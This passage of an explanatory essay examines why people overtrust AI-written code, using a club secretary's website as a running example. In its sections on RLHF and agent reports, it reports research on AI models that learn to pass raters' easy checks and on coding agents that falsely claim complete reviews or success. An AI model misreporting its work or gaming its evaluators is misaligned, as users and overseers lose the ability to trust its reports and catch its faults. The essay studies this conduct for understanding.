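3. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step explanation of how each part causes the next to move or change.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again on the same scale.

People's final ratings of their understanding were lower than their first. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, such as national capitals, or of procedures, such as how to cook pasta. Later studies have found this overestimation in experts as well as novices.

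One explanation is that people answer an easier question than the one they were asked. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who is trying to pair a phone with a Bluetooth speaker and asks "How does this work?" They want to know which buttons to press, not how short-range radio waves work. Similarly, the secretary knows how to change a member's address by opening the record, typing and pressing "save". If someone asks whether he understands how the site handles addresses, he may say yes because he knows the procedure, even if he doesn't know where the address goes or who else can read it.

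Seeing the code might not help users much. In *Measuring Spreadsheet Formula Understandability* (2012), 40 spreadsheet users rated 15 formulas and then tried to explain them. They judged fairly well whether they had understood a formula's meaning, but tended to overestimate their ability to work with it. For several formulas, participants typically said that the formula was easy and that they could change it.

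The illusion is about understanding, so someone can overrate how well they understand a zip and still be right that it works. But if the secretary thinks he already knows how the site protects addresses, he may not ask. A simple remedy is to have him try to explain it. If he can't say what stops a stranger from opening the membership list, he knows what to ask the tool or a programmer.

### Leaving the checking to the tool

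Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice instead of seeking and weighing other information. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had people do a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that monitored the systems and recommended actions. The aid was very reliable but not perfect. When it failed to point out an event, people who had it missed the event more often than people who had no aid. People with the aid also followed its wrong recommendations even when other instruments, which were always correct, contradicted it.

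The secretary could make both kinds of error. He might not look for a problem because the tool hasn't reported one, or he might accept its statement that payments carry over into the new year without entering a January date to check. But not all of his trust is bias. The people in the flight experiment had correct instruments to check against, while the secretary has no way to check most of what the tool reports about the code. The tool is also far better at programming than he is, and deferring to greater expertise is usually sensible. The experiment therefore applies mainly to the things he could have checked but didn't.

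### What non-programmers think of AI code

Despite these habits, people who can't program don't seem to have a high opinion of AI code, judging by their own accounts. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2025) collected 518 accounts of vibe coding from 101 blogs, forums and similar sources. The writers often described feeling instant success, yet most thought the code was fast but flawed. Many skipped testing or asked the tool to check its own work.

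For their 2026 survey of 162 vibe coders, Fawzy and colleagues turned these themes into statements that people rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are some of the median answers from the three groups of 54:

| Statement, slightly shortened | Non-developers | Novices | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code is useful for quick prototypes but often flawed | 4 | 4 | 4 |
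| The code is often fragile or error-prone | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| The code looks correct but hides deeper problems | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| I usually run the code once to see if it works | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| If there is an error, I prompt again instead of debugging by hand | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| I sometimes give up on debugging because I can't understand the code | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The groups showed no statistically significant difference on any of the six statements about code quality, three of which are in the table. They did differ significantly on the last two rows, which concern debugging. Professionals also reported checking the code before use more often than non-developers.

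The researchers then used a regression to estimate how each of four factors was related to people's answers about checking, holding the others constant. The factors were the person's group, how long they had been vibe coding, how many hours a week they did it, and how many hours a week they wrote code without it. Only the last predicted checking. Each step up in hours of independent coding multiplied the odds of a higher answer by 1.15 (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.31), which roughly doubles the odds over the five steps from the lowest band to the highest.

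So practice in coding may matter more than being a professional, but the evidence for this is weak. Nearly half the non-developers never coded independently, while about half the professionals did so for 11 hours a week or more, so the two factors are hard to separate. Being a professional multiplied the odds by 1.40 in the same model, with an interval from 0.83 to 2.34, so it could still have a sizeable effect. The survey also can't show that practice causes checking, since careful people may both check more and prefer to write their own code.

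The non-developers did not rate the quality of AI code higher than the professionals did. This is evidence against the simple version of the Dunning-Kruger argument, in which non-programmers think AI code is good because they can't see what is wrong with it. A large difference would probably have shown up in a sample of this size, although a small one might not. People can learn that AI code often has faults without reading it, from the news or from their own failed attempts.

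A weaker version of the argument still holds, because the survey's statements were about AI code in general and nobody had to judge a particular program. The secretary can agree that such code often hides deeper problems and still believe his own website is fine because he tried it twenty times. It's also unclear what non-developers mean by "checking" code they can't read, since some may mean running it again.

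### The open membership list

The secretary's website has three silent defects. The most serious is a missing access check, which means the site doesn't verify that people are allowed to have what they request.

When he logs in, a button labelled "Members" appears and leads to the full list. When an ordinary member logs in, the button isn't there. He tried both and concluded that the list was private. But the site only hides the button. Anyone who enters the list's web address directly can see the list, because the site doesn't check who they are. Members' own pages have a similar fault. The page where member 57 corrects her home address has a web address ending in 57, and if she changes this to 58, she can see and alter the next member's home address.

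*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* cites an official 2025 vulnerability record, CVE-2025-48757, about sites made on the app-building platform Lovable. The databases behind these sites should have rules for which rows each visitor may read or change, but the rules were insufficient, so attackers could access users' data without logging in. The record rates the severity at 9.3 out of 10. A site's owner could easily have missed the problem, because logged-in users see their own data whether or not strangers can see it too.

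The same paper measures how common such problems are. From 9,041 open-source applications made with Claude Code or Lovable, its authors drew a random sample of 200 that were live on the internet. AI had written at least 90% of the code in each. AI auditors examined every application four times, and two researchers then confirmed each vulnerability by hand. They found 1,186 in total:

- 91% of the applications had at least one vulnerability, and half of those affected had six or more.
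- 64% had at least one fault in access control, the most common category.
- 66% of the vulnerabilities were of high or critical severity.
- 55% of the vulnerabilities broke a rule that the user had not stated, such as scrambling passwords before storing them.

Smaller applications had fewer vulnerabilities, but the 15 smallest still averaged about two each. If the secretary's site is like the ones in the sample, he would be wrong to assume that it has no security holes, even if it worked well when he tried it.

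These figures don't show that AI tools write less secure websites than people do, because the researchers didn't audit a matching set of hand-written ones. They also don't show how many of the applications' makers could program. Some of the faults would have been easy to find without reading code. One application's login page let in anyone who entered a registered email address, because the tool had left a note to add the password check later but never added it. The secretary could have found this by typing a wrong password, but people trying out a login page naturally type the right one.

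The researchers also tested whether the wording of a request matters. For 70 of the vulnerabilities, they restored the application to its earlier state and asked an AI agent for the same feature again. With a short request of the kind a non-expert might write, the same vulnerability came back in 26% of runs. Asking for production-ready code cut this to 11%, while detailed technical instructions raised it to 46%, apparently because the agent followed them too literally. A stronger model given the short request also reproduced the vulnerability in 26% of runs. The secretary could easily have asked for production-ready code, so at least some of the risk doesn't depend on programming skill. But the experiment covers only known vulnerabilities, and no set-up prevented all of them.

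### Two people saving at once

The website's second silent defect appears when two people edit the same list at the same time. Suppose the treasurer opens the list of payments and starts ticking off members from a bank statement. Meanwhile, the secretary opens the list, ticks a member who has paid in cash, and saves. When the treasurer then saves, the site replaces the whole list with his version, which he opened before the secretary saved, so the secretary's tick disappears.

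Both men saw a message that the site had saved their changes, which was true at the time. A month later, the member gets a reminder for a fee she has already paid, and the treasurer assumes that the secretary forgot to record it. Programmers call this a lost update. A common way to prevent it is to give the list a version number and refuse to save if someone else has changed the list since the user opened it.

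The secretary made his tries alone and one at a time, so he could have made two thousand successful ones without finding this fault. He could have found it in two minutes with two browser windows, but only if he had thought to test that way. The audit of vibe-coded applications counted only security problems, so it gives no rate for lost updates.

### Code that is costly to change

The third silent defect does no harm until the club changes its rules. The site checks who counts as a current member in four places: at login, in the list, in the payment reminders and in the renewal form. The tool wrote the rule separately in each place. When the club introduces family memberships and the secretary asks for the change, the tool updates the rule everywhere except in the payment reminders, so the site sends reminders to the children.

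Missed changes can also create security holes. In one audited application, the tool added a check on who was making a request only to a new part of the program, leaving 11 older entry points open. The researchers traced 9% of the vulnerabilities to security measures that the tool had applied in one place but not in others.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) measured how code changed in 806 open-source projects after they adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. It compared them with 1,380 similar projects that did not adopt Cursor, to cancel out trends affecting all projects. Code complexity, a score that rises when code is harder to follow, increased by 42% relative to the comparison group, and automatic checks gave 30% more warnings of possible problems. The projects using Cursor added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month.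 This gain disappeared after two months, but the extra complexity and warnings persisted.

Much of the increase came from the projects having more code. In a further analysis that controlled more strictly for growth, Cursor no longer had a significant effect on warnings, and its effect on complexity fell to about 9%. The same analysis linked higher complexity and more warnings to slower progress afterwards. The secretary will face this slowdown too. In the study, though, the effect of complexity alone was probably too small to explain why the early gain disappeared. According to He and colleagues, some developers may also have become frustrated and stopped using the tool.

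These results may not apply well to his website. Most of the projects adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025, and AI models have improved a lot since then. The complexity score was also designed for code that people write and read. If an AI tool will make all future changes to the site, complexity matters only to the extent that it makes the tool slower or more likely to miss something. The secretary cannot tell from the screen whether it will do either when he puts the site online.

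### Qualities that buyers can't judge even after use

Some of what the secretary can't see falls under what economists call credence qualities, which buyers cannot judge even after normal use. Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the category in 1973, adding it to qualities that buyers can judge before they buy, such as the colour of a coat, and those they can judge only through use, such as the taste of tinned fish. One of their examples was the removal of an appendix. The patient feels the same afterwards whether the appendix was diseased or healthy, so a good recovery is no evidence that the operation was necessary. Goods and services with important credence qualities are called credence goods.

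A website has qualities of all these kinds. The secretary can judge the colours at a glance, but he will learn how fast the site is only by using it on a busy evening, and how hard it is to change only when he has to change it. The access check is a credence quality, because a site with a broken check behaves just like one with a working check until a stranger tries to get in. Even a year without complaints wouldn't show that the check works, since someone could copy the membership list without the club noticing. Similarly, Aristotle's householder can judge the rooms better than the builder can, but he can't judge the wiring behind the walls.

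This affects what the makers of AI tools have reason to improve. Customers reward a tool for sites that look good and work the first time, but they can't reward it for an access check they don't know about. Darby and Karni were mainly concerned with fraud, such as a repairer who recommends unnecessary work because the customer can't tell. An AI tool can leave its user with a bad site without anyone cheating. In the experiment that repeated 70 requests, the agent explicitly recognised the security risk in 21% of the runs where the vulnerability came back, and often left a warning or a comment instead of a fix. The researchers found no such acknowledgement in the other runs, so the agent, like its user, may not have recognised the risk.

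Whether something is a credence quality also depends on how hard it is for the buyer to find out more. The secretary will never discover the missing access check by using the site as a member would, but a programmer could find it in a few minutes by requesting the membership list without logging in. The secretary could do this himself if someone told him what to type.

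## How the tool's own signals can overstate success

The faults left in the secretary's website are the ones that neither he nor the tool detected. The company behind the tool may have filtered faults in the same way when it trained the model. If the people who judged the model's answers missed certain kinds of faults, training did little to stop the model from producing them.

### Training on what people notice

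Training from human feedback, which researchers call reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), usually has three steps:

1. People rate a model's outputs, often by picking the better of two.
2. The developers train a second model to predict these ratings, because asking people about every output would cost too much. Its prediction serves as the reward.
3. They adjust the first model, over many rounds, so that its outputs earn a higher reward.

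A fault lowers the reward only to the extent that raters notice it. Suppose raters notice nine in ten crashes but only one in ten missing access checks, and they reject a program whenever they notice a fault. They will approve 10% of the programs that crash, 90% of those with a missing access check, and all of those with neither fault. Eliminating crashes therefore raises the reward much more than adding the access check does. If the check makes the program slightly more awkward to use, raters may prefer the version without it.

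AI models are adjusted over many rounds to please raters, which is a reason to expect faults in their code to be harder to see than equally serious faults in human code. Human programmers also correct the mistakes they notice, but they haven't been through this process.

Training could make the tool better to use even if users then accept a larger share of its faulty programs. Suppose 50 out of 100 programs were faulty and users accepted 30% of those, or 15 programs. If training leaves only 10 faulty programs and users accept 9 of them, the false acceptance rate has tripled, but fewer faulty programs get through. If approval rises and correctness doesn't, more faulty programs would probably get through.

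### Ten students and the two easiest tests

In an early demonstration, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to solve difficult programming problems. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct if it passed them all.

The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they instead rewarded the model for programs that passed the two easiest of a problem's tests. They chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly judged programs by writing a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average. The reward correlated with people's later verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as the verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

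Ten computer science or electronic engineering students, all experienced in Python, then judged programs the model had written before and after this training. They had ten minutes for each program, could run it and write their own tests, and earned more for correct verdicts. They didn't know which version of the model had written each program.

The students approved 14.3 percentage points more of the model's programs after its training, although correctness barely changed. The share of wrong verdicts rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. On problems that both versions of the model got wrong, the false acceptance rate rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless.

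After training, the model's faulty programs were harder to catch. Before training, they typically failed the first test a student wrote, but afterwards some passed all three to five. In one example, the student missed the errors in the trained model's program, which passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, but caught those in the earlier version's program, which passed 58.3%. The trained model's faulty programs were also more tangled, so students had to rely more on testing, and they contained fewer of the common mistakes that students looked for first. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the model became more accurate and misled people far less often when it was wrong.

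The experiment used a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), which is tiny by 2026 standards, and two easy tests as a crude substitute for human ratings. Nine of the ten students made more errors after the model's training, but with so few people the result barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). Wen and colleagues compared two versions of a model rather than AI code with human code, and they didn't test anyone who couldn't program.

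If the mechanism operates in current tools, it weakens the evidence from the secretary's twenty tries. He tries the obvious things, as a rater probably would, so his tries may resemble the checks the model was trained to pass.

### Reports of work that agents had not done

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) examines a related question in newer models, which is whether a coding agent's final report matches what it did. Twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and versions of GPT-5.6, had to review sets of files for tasks such as a security audit of a billing service. Each set was small enough for every model to handle at once, and a file counted as read if the agent had seen a single line unique to it.

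Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, the report explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the unread files. Runs with a false claim of completeness missed 58.2% of the defects researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% for runs that opened every file. If the secretary asked his tool to check the whole site for security problems and it reported a complete review, he would have no easy way to tell whether that was true.

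These rates don't apply to all coding work. The researchers made the reviews demanding partly because simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour.

Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways that training could have caused these false claims. Graders may have given high marks to convincing summaries without checking the work behind them. Or the training tasks may have been easy enough that models always did what they reported, so the reward never separated doing the work from claiming to have done it. They didn't test either explanation, but they cite OpenAI, which blamed false claims by an earlier model, o3, on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by giving the model impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs.

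False claims were less common in *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), which had coding agents build or improve other AI agents, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. The builders received a written requirement and a few example cases, and the researchers tested the finished products on cases the builders hadn't seen. The builders' own records contradicted claims of completion in 6 of 42 final reports on products built from scratch and in 3 of 19 reports on attempts to improve an existing agent. No report that admitted partial failure was contradicted in this way, so an admission of failure may deserve more trust than a claim of success.

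The other 52 reports, about 85%, didn't necessarily describe working products. Products built from scratch averaged 11.2 points out of 100 on the unseen cases. Eleven of these products had scored at least 90 on the example cases but averaged 9.9 on the unseen ones. An agent can therefore accurately report that everything it tried worked and still deliver a product that mostly doesn't work. Reading the code might not have revealed this. With the weakest builder excluded, an AI judge reviewing the source code gave products that scored zero in use almost the same average mark as the others (44.2 and 45.8).

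Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them, or 37%. Some of these errors are trivial, such as a wrong count of to-do items, so this is not the share of tasks that failed. The researchers did not count claims they couldn't settle, so the figure may also be too low. The sessions came from developers who had agreed to publish their logs, who may not be typical.

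The researchers also classified 339 claims that the agent withdrew or corrected after users challenged them. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated what its work achieved, sometimes when tests really had passed. In one case, an agent tested a plug-in with a stand-in for the program it belonged to. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that the plug-in should start normally, but it froze when the user tried it.

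Reports can also mislead by leaving things out. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that readers who had only an agent's reports could answer 52.0% of questions about the state of a task, compared with 92.7% for readers who had the full record of the agent's work. The agents answered 93.6% when asked. The secretary may therefore be able to learn much of what he isn't told by asking, for example, which attempts failed and which parts nobody has tested.

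### Whether models show a Dunning-Kruger effect

A model can state how confident it is, as well as report what it did. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* asked six models multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages and had them rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 1. The models were also shown pairs of questions and picked the one they were more confident about. The researchers turned these choices into scores with methods used to rate chess players.

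Weaker models, such as Mistral and Phi-3, overestimated their performance more than GPT-4o did. Models were also overconfident about rare languages such as COBOL and Prolog, but well calibrated or even underconfident about Python and JavaScript. That is mildly reassuring for the secretary, since his tool probably used a common language. But these models are now old, and answering a quiz question is much easier than building a website.

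Calling this pattern a "Dunning-Kruger effect" claims more than the results show, because subtracting accuracy from confidence can produce the pattern by itself. The paper's summary correlations don't settle the matter, because they relate performance to the gap between the two measures of confidence, not to overestimation. The paper leaves open whether the effect is purely statistical, and it points out that some explanations for people, such as an overly positive view of oneself, don't apply to models. "Overconfidence about rare languages" describes the finding without implying that it has the same cause as in people.

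To show a dual burden in models, a study would have to find that they are worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones where they are less skilled. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models tell success from failure, but didn't test whether this varies with skill. Three models attempted 100 difficult programming tasks, and a fresh copy of each model estimated the probability that the finished code was correct.

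| Model | Average estimate | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The estimates were also a poor guide to which attempts had succeeded. In a random pair of one successful and one failed attempt, the successful one had the higher estimate only 51% to 58% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. However, the models making the estimates could read the code but not run it. Coding agents can normally run what they write, which gives them much better evidence.

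### How often a report of success is right

Because coding agents run tests and repair many faults before the user sees anything, their reports of success are often right. How often depends on how many tasks succeed as well as on how honestly the agent reports failure. Let *s* be the share of tasks that succeed and *f* the share of failures that the agent nevertheless reports as successes. If it reports every real success, the share of its success reports that are right is:

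*s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *f*)

| Tasks that succeed | Reports right if 20% of failures are reported as successes | Reports right if 80% are |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | 96% |
| 80% | 95% | 83% |
| 50% | 83% | 56% |
| 20% | 56% | 24% |

Even when an agent rarely reports failure, its reports of success are usually right on easy work, but they are usually wrong on hard work.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, found false claims of success outside programming too. Of 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations, 8,146 succeeded and 616 failed but ended with the agent claiming success. If the agents reported all the real successes, about 93% of their success reports were right. The agents falsely claimed success in 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks, but in only 3% of failed telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result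 independently. Advani cautions that more settings with such checks are needed to show that checking caused the lower rate.

*CURA* (2026) compared two agents that operate a computer on the user's behalf. The stronger one completed 80.3% of its tasks, and 80.7% of its claims of success were right. It never reported failure, so users learned almost nothing from a claim of success beyond the agent's general success rate. The weaker agent completed 31.3% of its tasks, and 44.9% of its claims of success were right. Its claims were less reliable but more informative, because it reported failure 142 times.

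Reports also seem to be more reliable at the end of a task than during it. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) found that the most extreme system reported its status reliably 97.4% of the time after finishing the work, but only 8.2% of the time along the way. Newer models may also be improving. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it has completed a task. But rates of false reporting vary greatly by task. According to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, an earlier Anthropic document reported that Fable 5 summarized code dishonestly 4.6% of the time, down from 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. In the file reviews by Smyth and colleagues, Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of 100 runs.

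The secretary should therefore trust some parts of the tool's report more than others. A statement that members can log in is very likely true, because coding tools usually get this right and the tool can test it. A statement that the site has no security holes deserves much less trust. The audit of vibe-coded applications found vulnerabilities in all but 9% of them. If the secretary's tool does equally well and reports half of its failures, a statement that the site is secure will be right about one time in six.

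## Experiments on whether people catch faulty AI code

When a tool wrongly reports success, often only the user can catch the error. Two experiments from 2026 measured how well programmers catch such errors by giving them AI-written code with known faults and counting how much of it they accepted. This method avoids the statistical problems of self-ratings.

### Silent defects in six small programs

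In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 Python users complete six short tasks with a coding agent. Of these users, 6 rated themselves beginners (able to write simple scripts), 23 intermediate and 7 advanced. In each task, they read what a function (a small named part of a program) had to do and asked the agent to write it. They could then read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs, and question the agent. The code had to pass some automatic checks before they handed it in, but the researchers warned them that these covered only basic functionality.

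The researchers controlled what the agent wrote. For each person, two of the six programs were correct, two had a defect that made the checks fail and a comment pointing out the problem, and two had a silent defect and passed the checks. In a billing task, for example, the function had to add up each member's charges and subtract refunds, but the faulty code ignored the refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose this, because the total should be zero. In a timetable task, the function had to merge overlapping classes in the same room. The faulty code also merged back-to-back classes because it used `<=` instead of `<`, the same error as on the ticket page.

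People fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. They did not fix the other 43, a false acceptance rate of 61%, although they had noticed four of these. Results varied widely by task, with 9 of 12 people fixing the billing defect and 1 of 12 fixing the timetable defect.

Skill seemed to matter too. Beginners fixed 16.7% of their silent defects, intermediate users 39.1% and advanced users 57.1%. People who often gave AI agents long tasks did no better than people who rarely did, so practice with the tools apparently doesn't teach people to catch the tools' mistakes.

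### Confidence, time and warnings

In 65 of the 71 cases, people did more than trust the automatic checks, but their extra checks often could not have exposed the defect, such as rerunning the example supplied with the task or asking the agent to check its own work. The secretary's twenty tries of his website had the same weakness. In 35 cases people produced a result that did expose the defect, but in five of those they didn't realise what the result meant.

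After each task, people rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their program met all the requirements. In 34 of the 43 cases where a defect remained (79%), they answered 4 or 5. Average confidence was slightly lower for these programs than for the ones they had fixed (4.12 versus 4.30 in the first three tasks, and 3.94 versus 4.22 in the last three), but the difference was far too small to make confidence a reliable sign of whether a defect remained.

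Between the two sets of tasks, the researchers showed people how their first three programs had performed. The share of silent defects fixed then rose from 27.8% to 51.4%, while confidence hardly changed. Some of this improvement may be due to the laboratory setting. One participant said the results made them suspect a trap, and four of the six programs did start out faulty, probably a higher share than most users are used to.

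People can be less confident when asked about their ability to check code in general. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) surveyed students who had built applications with AI agents. Of these students, 58% believed they could notice when an agent departed from what they wanted, but only 36% believed they could assess whether its code was correct. The survey of vibe coders also found that respondents were aware that AI code has faults. Such doubts may fade once a particular program has passed its checks.

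Ratings of thoroughness were more useful than ratings of confidence. Sixteen people fixed one of their two silent defects and missed the other. On average, they said they had checked the fixed program more thoroughly, by 0.93 points out of 5. However, finding a defect may itself make people feel they have been thorough.

The time people took is similarly hard to interpret. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, but some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. People also spent longer on the timetable task than on the billing task (8.7 minutes compared with 6.1), yet nearly all of them missed the timetable defect.

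A visible failure may make people more alert for a short time. When a silent defect came straight after a program that had failed its checks, people fixed the defect in 12 of 24 cases (50%). When they worked on a correct program in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11 (9.1%). Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a single success can restore people's trust, but they call the evidence preliminary because the 11 cases came from only six people.

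Another reason for caution is that these six people fixed one in eleven, far below the 39% fixed by those who encountered the silent defect before the visible failure. If the warning had merely worn off, the two groups should have done about equally well. Either a success after a failure makes people unusually trusting, or chance played a large part.

### Judging a single line of code

Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, also counted how often people rejected correct code. They had 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers, judge correct and incorrect AI-written assertions.

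An assertion is a line in a program stating something that should be true at that point. If it turns out to be false when the program runs, the program stops with an error. On the ticket page, a programmer could add:

`assert price == 4 or price == 7`

This would stop the page from charging anyone £40. It would not catch the fault that charges a sixteen-year-old £4, so it is correct but incomplete. Language models can write assertions, and some researchers hope people can review a few of them instead of reading a whole program. That would work only if people can tell good assertions from bad ones.

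Each programmer saw ten short functions, each with a description and an assertion about its result. They were asked to assume that the function worked and judge whether the assertion described its behaviour correctly. An assertion counted as incorrect if it would raise an error for at least one correct result.

One of the functions, `has_close_elements`, takes a list of numbers and says whether any two of them are closer together than a given threshold. Kaufman and colleagues use it to show what can go wrong. With the variables renamed, so that `answer` stands for the function's answer, their assertion is:

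`assert not answer or any(abs(a - b) < threshold for a in numbers for b in numbers if a != b)`

The assertion checks that either the answer is "no" or the list contains two different numbers that are closer together than the threshold. It has two faults, although it sounds right. It accepts every "no" without checking the list, so a function that always answered "no" would pass. It also requires the two numbers to differ in value, when it should only require them to be at different positions in the list. Suppose the list is 2, 2, 9 and the threshold is 1. The correct answer is "yes" because the two 2s are zero apart. But the assertion skips pairs of equal numbers and finds no other close pair, so it raises an error when the function correctly answers "yes".

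Overall, programmers accepted 73.9% of the correct assertions and rejected 49.0% of the incorrect ones. For `has_close_elements`, they accepted the correct assertion 76.9% of the time and rejected the incorrect one 17.6% of the time. But for a function about matching brackets, they rejected the incorrect assertion 82.4% of the time and accepted the correct one only 18.2% of the time.

Programmers' average confidence was about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, regardless of whether the assertion was correct or whether they judged it correctly. Those who rejected an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average, while those who accepted one took 97 seconds. The programmers did not make repairs, so this is better evidence than the coding tasks provide that finding a fault takes longer than overlooking it.

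Some assertions came with an explanation in English. Kaufman and colleagues had expected explanations to help, but even accurate ones made no significant difference to accuracy. Incomplete explanations, which left out one of the assertion's conditions, made people more confident than no explanation (4.25 compared with 3.99). Accuracy was 54.3% with an incomplete explanation and 62.7% with none. The researchers treat that difference as anecdotal, but accuracy was significantly lower with incomplete explanations than with accurate ones. If explanations of whole programs work the same way, the tool's summary could make the secretary more confident without making them better informed.

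In a follow-up, ten other programmers thought aloud while judging five assertions each. When they judged an assertion incorrect, they had usually worked through a counterexample, but mostly to confirm an existing suspicion. They seldom looked for one when an assertion seemed fine. They relied at least partly on intuition in 12 of the 50 judgements, and those 12 included 7 of the 11 wrong ones.

### What an acceptance is worth

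Psychologists separate the ability to tell two things apart from a general tendency to say yes. The usual measure of the ability is *d′* ("d-prime"). It compares how often people accept correct items with how often they accept incorrect ones, after the function *z* has converted each proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. The programmers accepted 73.9% of the correct assertions and 51.0% of the incorrect ones, so:

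*d′* = *z*(0.739) − *z*(0.510) = 0.640 − 0.025 ≈ 0.62

Someone who can't tell the difference has a *d′* of 0, and someone who judges 95% of both kinds correctly has a *d′* of about 3.3. The programmers were therefore much closer to guessing than to reliable judgement. This is an average over people and functions that varied a lot, so some individuals may have done much better.

The tendency to say yes, measured as minus the average of the same two *z* values, is −0.33. Zero means no preference, and a negative number means a lean towards acceptance. Removing the lean would barely improve overall accuracy. If half of the assertions were correct, the programmers would be right 61% of the time. A judge with the same *d′* and no preference would be right 62% of the time, accepting 62% of the correct assertions and 38% of the incorrect ones. Telling people to be more suspicious would therefore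 mostly replace wrong acceptances with wrong rejections. That could still be worthwhile where accepting a fault is much worse than rejecting sound work, as with the club's membership list.

How much an acceptance tells anyone also depends on how many assertions were correct to begin with. If that share is *p*, the chance that an accepted assertion is correct is:

0.739 × *p* / (0.739 × *p* + 0.510 × (1 − *p*))

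| Correct before anyone checks | Correct if a programmer accepts it | Correct if a programmer rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59% | 35% |
| 70% | 77% | 55% |
| 90% | 93% | 83% |
| 99% | 99% | 98% |

If 90% of a tool's assertions are correct, a programmer's approval raises the chance that an assertion is correct only to about 93%. Most of the assertions the programmer rejects would also be correct. As tools improve, review by someone at this level of accuracy adds less, and a larger share of their objections will be wrong.

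A similar calculation works for the silent defects. If 10% of programs have one and users accept every sound program, a generous assumption, then 92% of the programs that beginners accept would be sound, compared with 94% for intermediate users and 95% for advanced users. The differences look small because most of the programs were sound anyway. But out of 100 programs, beginners would accept about eight of the ten faulty ones and advanced users about four.

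### Security and confidence since 2022

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues ran the best-known early experiment, on code security, for *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022). They gave 47 people, mostly students, five short programming tasks. Thirty-three could use an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model, and 14 worked without AI.

In one task, people had to write code that adds a student's name and age to a database. An insecure solution pastes whatever the user types straight into the database command, so an attacker can type a command of their own, which is called SQL injection. Among people with the assistant, 36% wrote code with this weakness, compared with 7% of the others. On average, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure in all five tasks, although their code was less secure in four of them.

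The evidence for the security difference is weaker than these percentages suggest. When Perry and colleagues controlled for people's background and corrected for testing several tasks, the assistant's effect was not statistically significant in any single task. The effect across all tasks combined just missed the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.056).

Among people who had the assistant, those who trusted it most tended to have the worst code. In a task about restricting users to one folder, people with insecure solutions rated their trust in the assistant's security at 4.0 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.5 for people with secure solutions. Too much trust may have led people to accept bad code, or people who knew about security may have had reasons to trust the assistant less.

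Later experiments have not clearly confirmed that AI makes people more confident about security. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) had 44 professional developers attempt one security task with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and another without it. On the harder task, 20 of the 22 people with Copilot produced working code, compared with 10 of the 22 without it. None of the solutions was fully secure.

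Every solution was insecure, but few of the developers recognised this, even though they knew that the researchers would assess security. Across both tasks, there were 8 cases without Copilot and 3 with it in which a developer disagreed that their solution was secure, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Because nobody wrote secure code, the experiment can't show whether developers who did would have been any more confident.

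In a larger experiment, *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) had 159 developers, mostly freelancers, build part of a web application with the free version of Google's Gemini, with the paid version, or without AI. Working solutions passed an average of 2.07 out of five security checks with the free version, 2.26 with the paid version and 1.81 without AI, but the differences were not statistically significant. All three groups rated the security of their solutions at between 5.2 and 5.5 out of 7.

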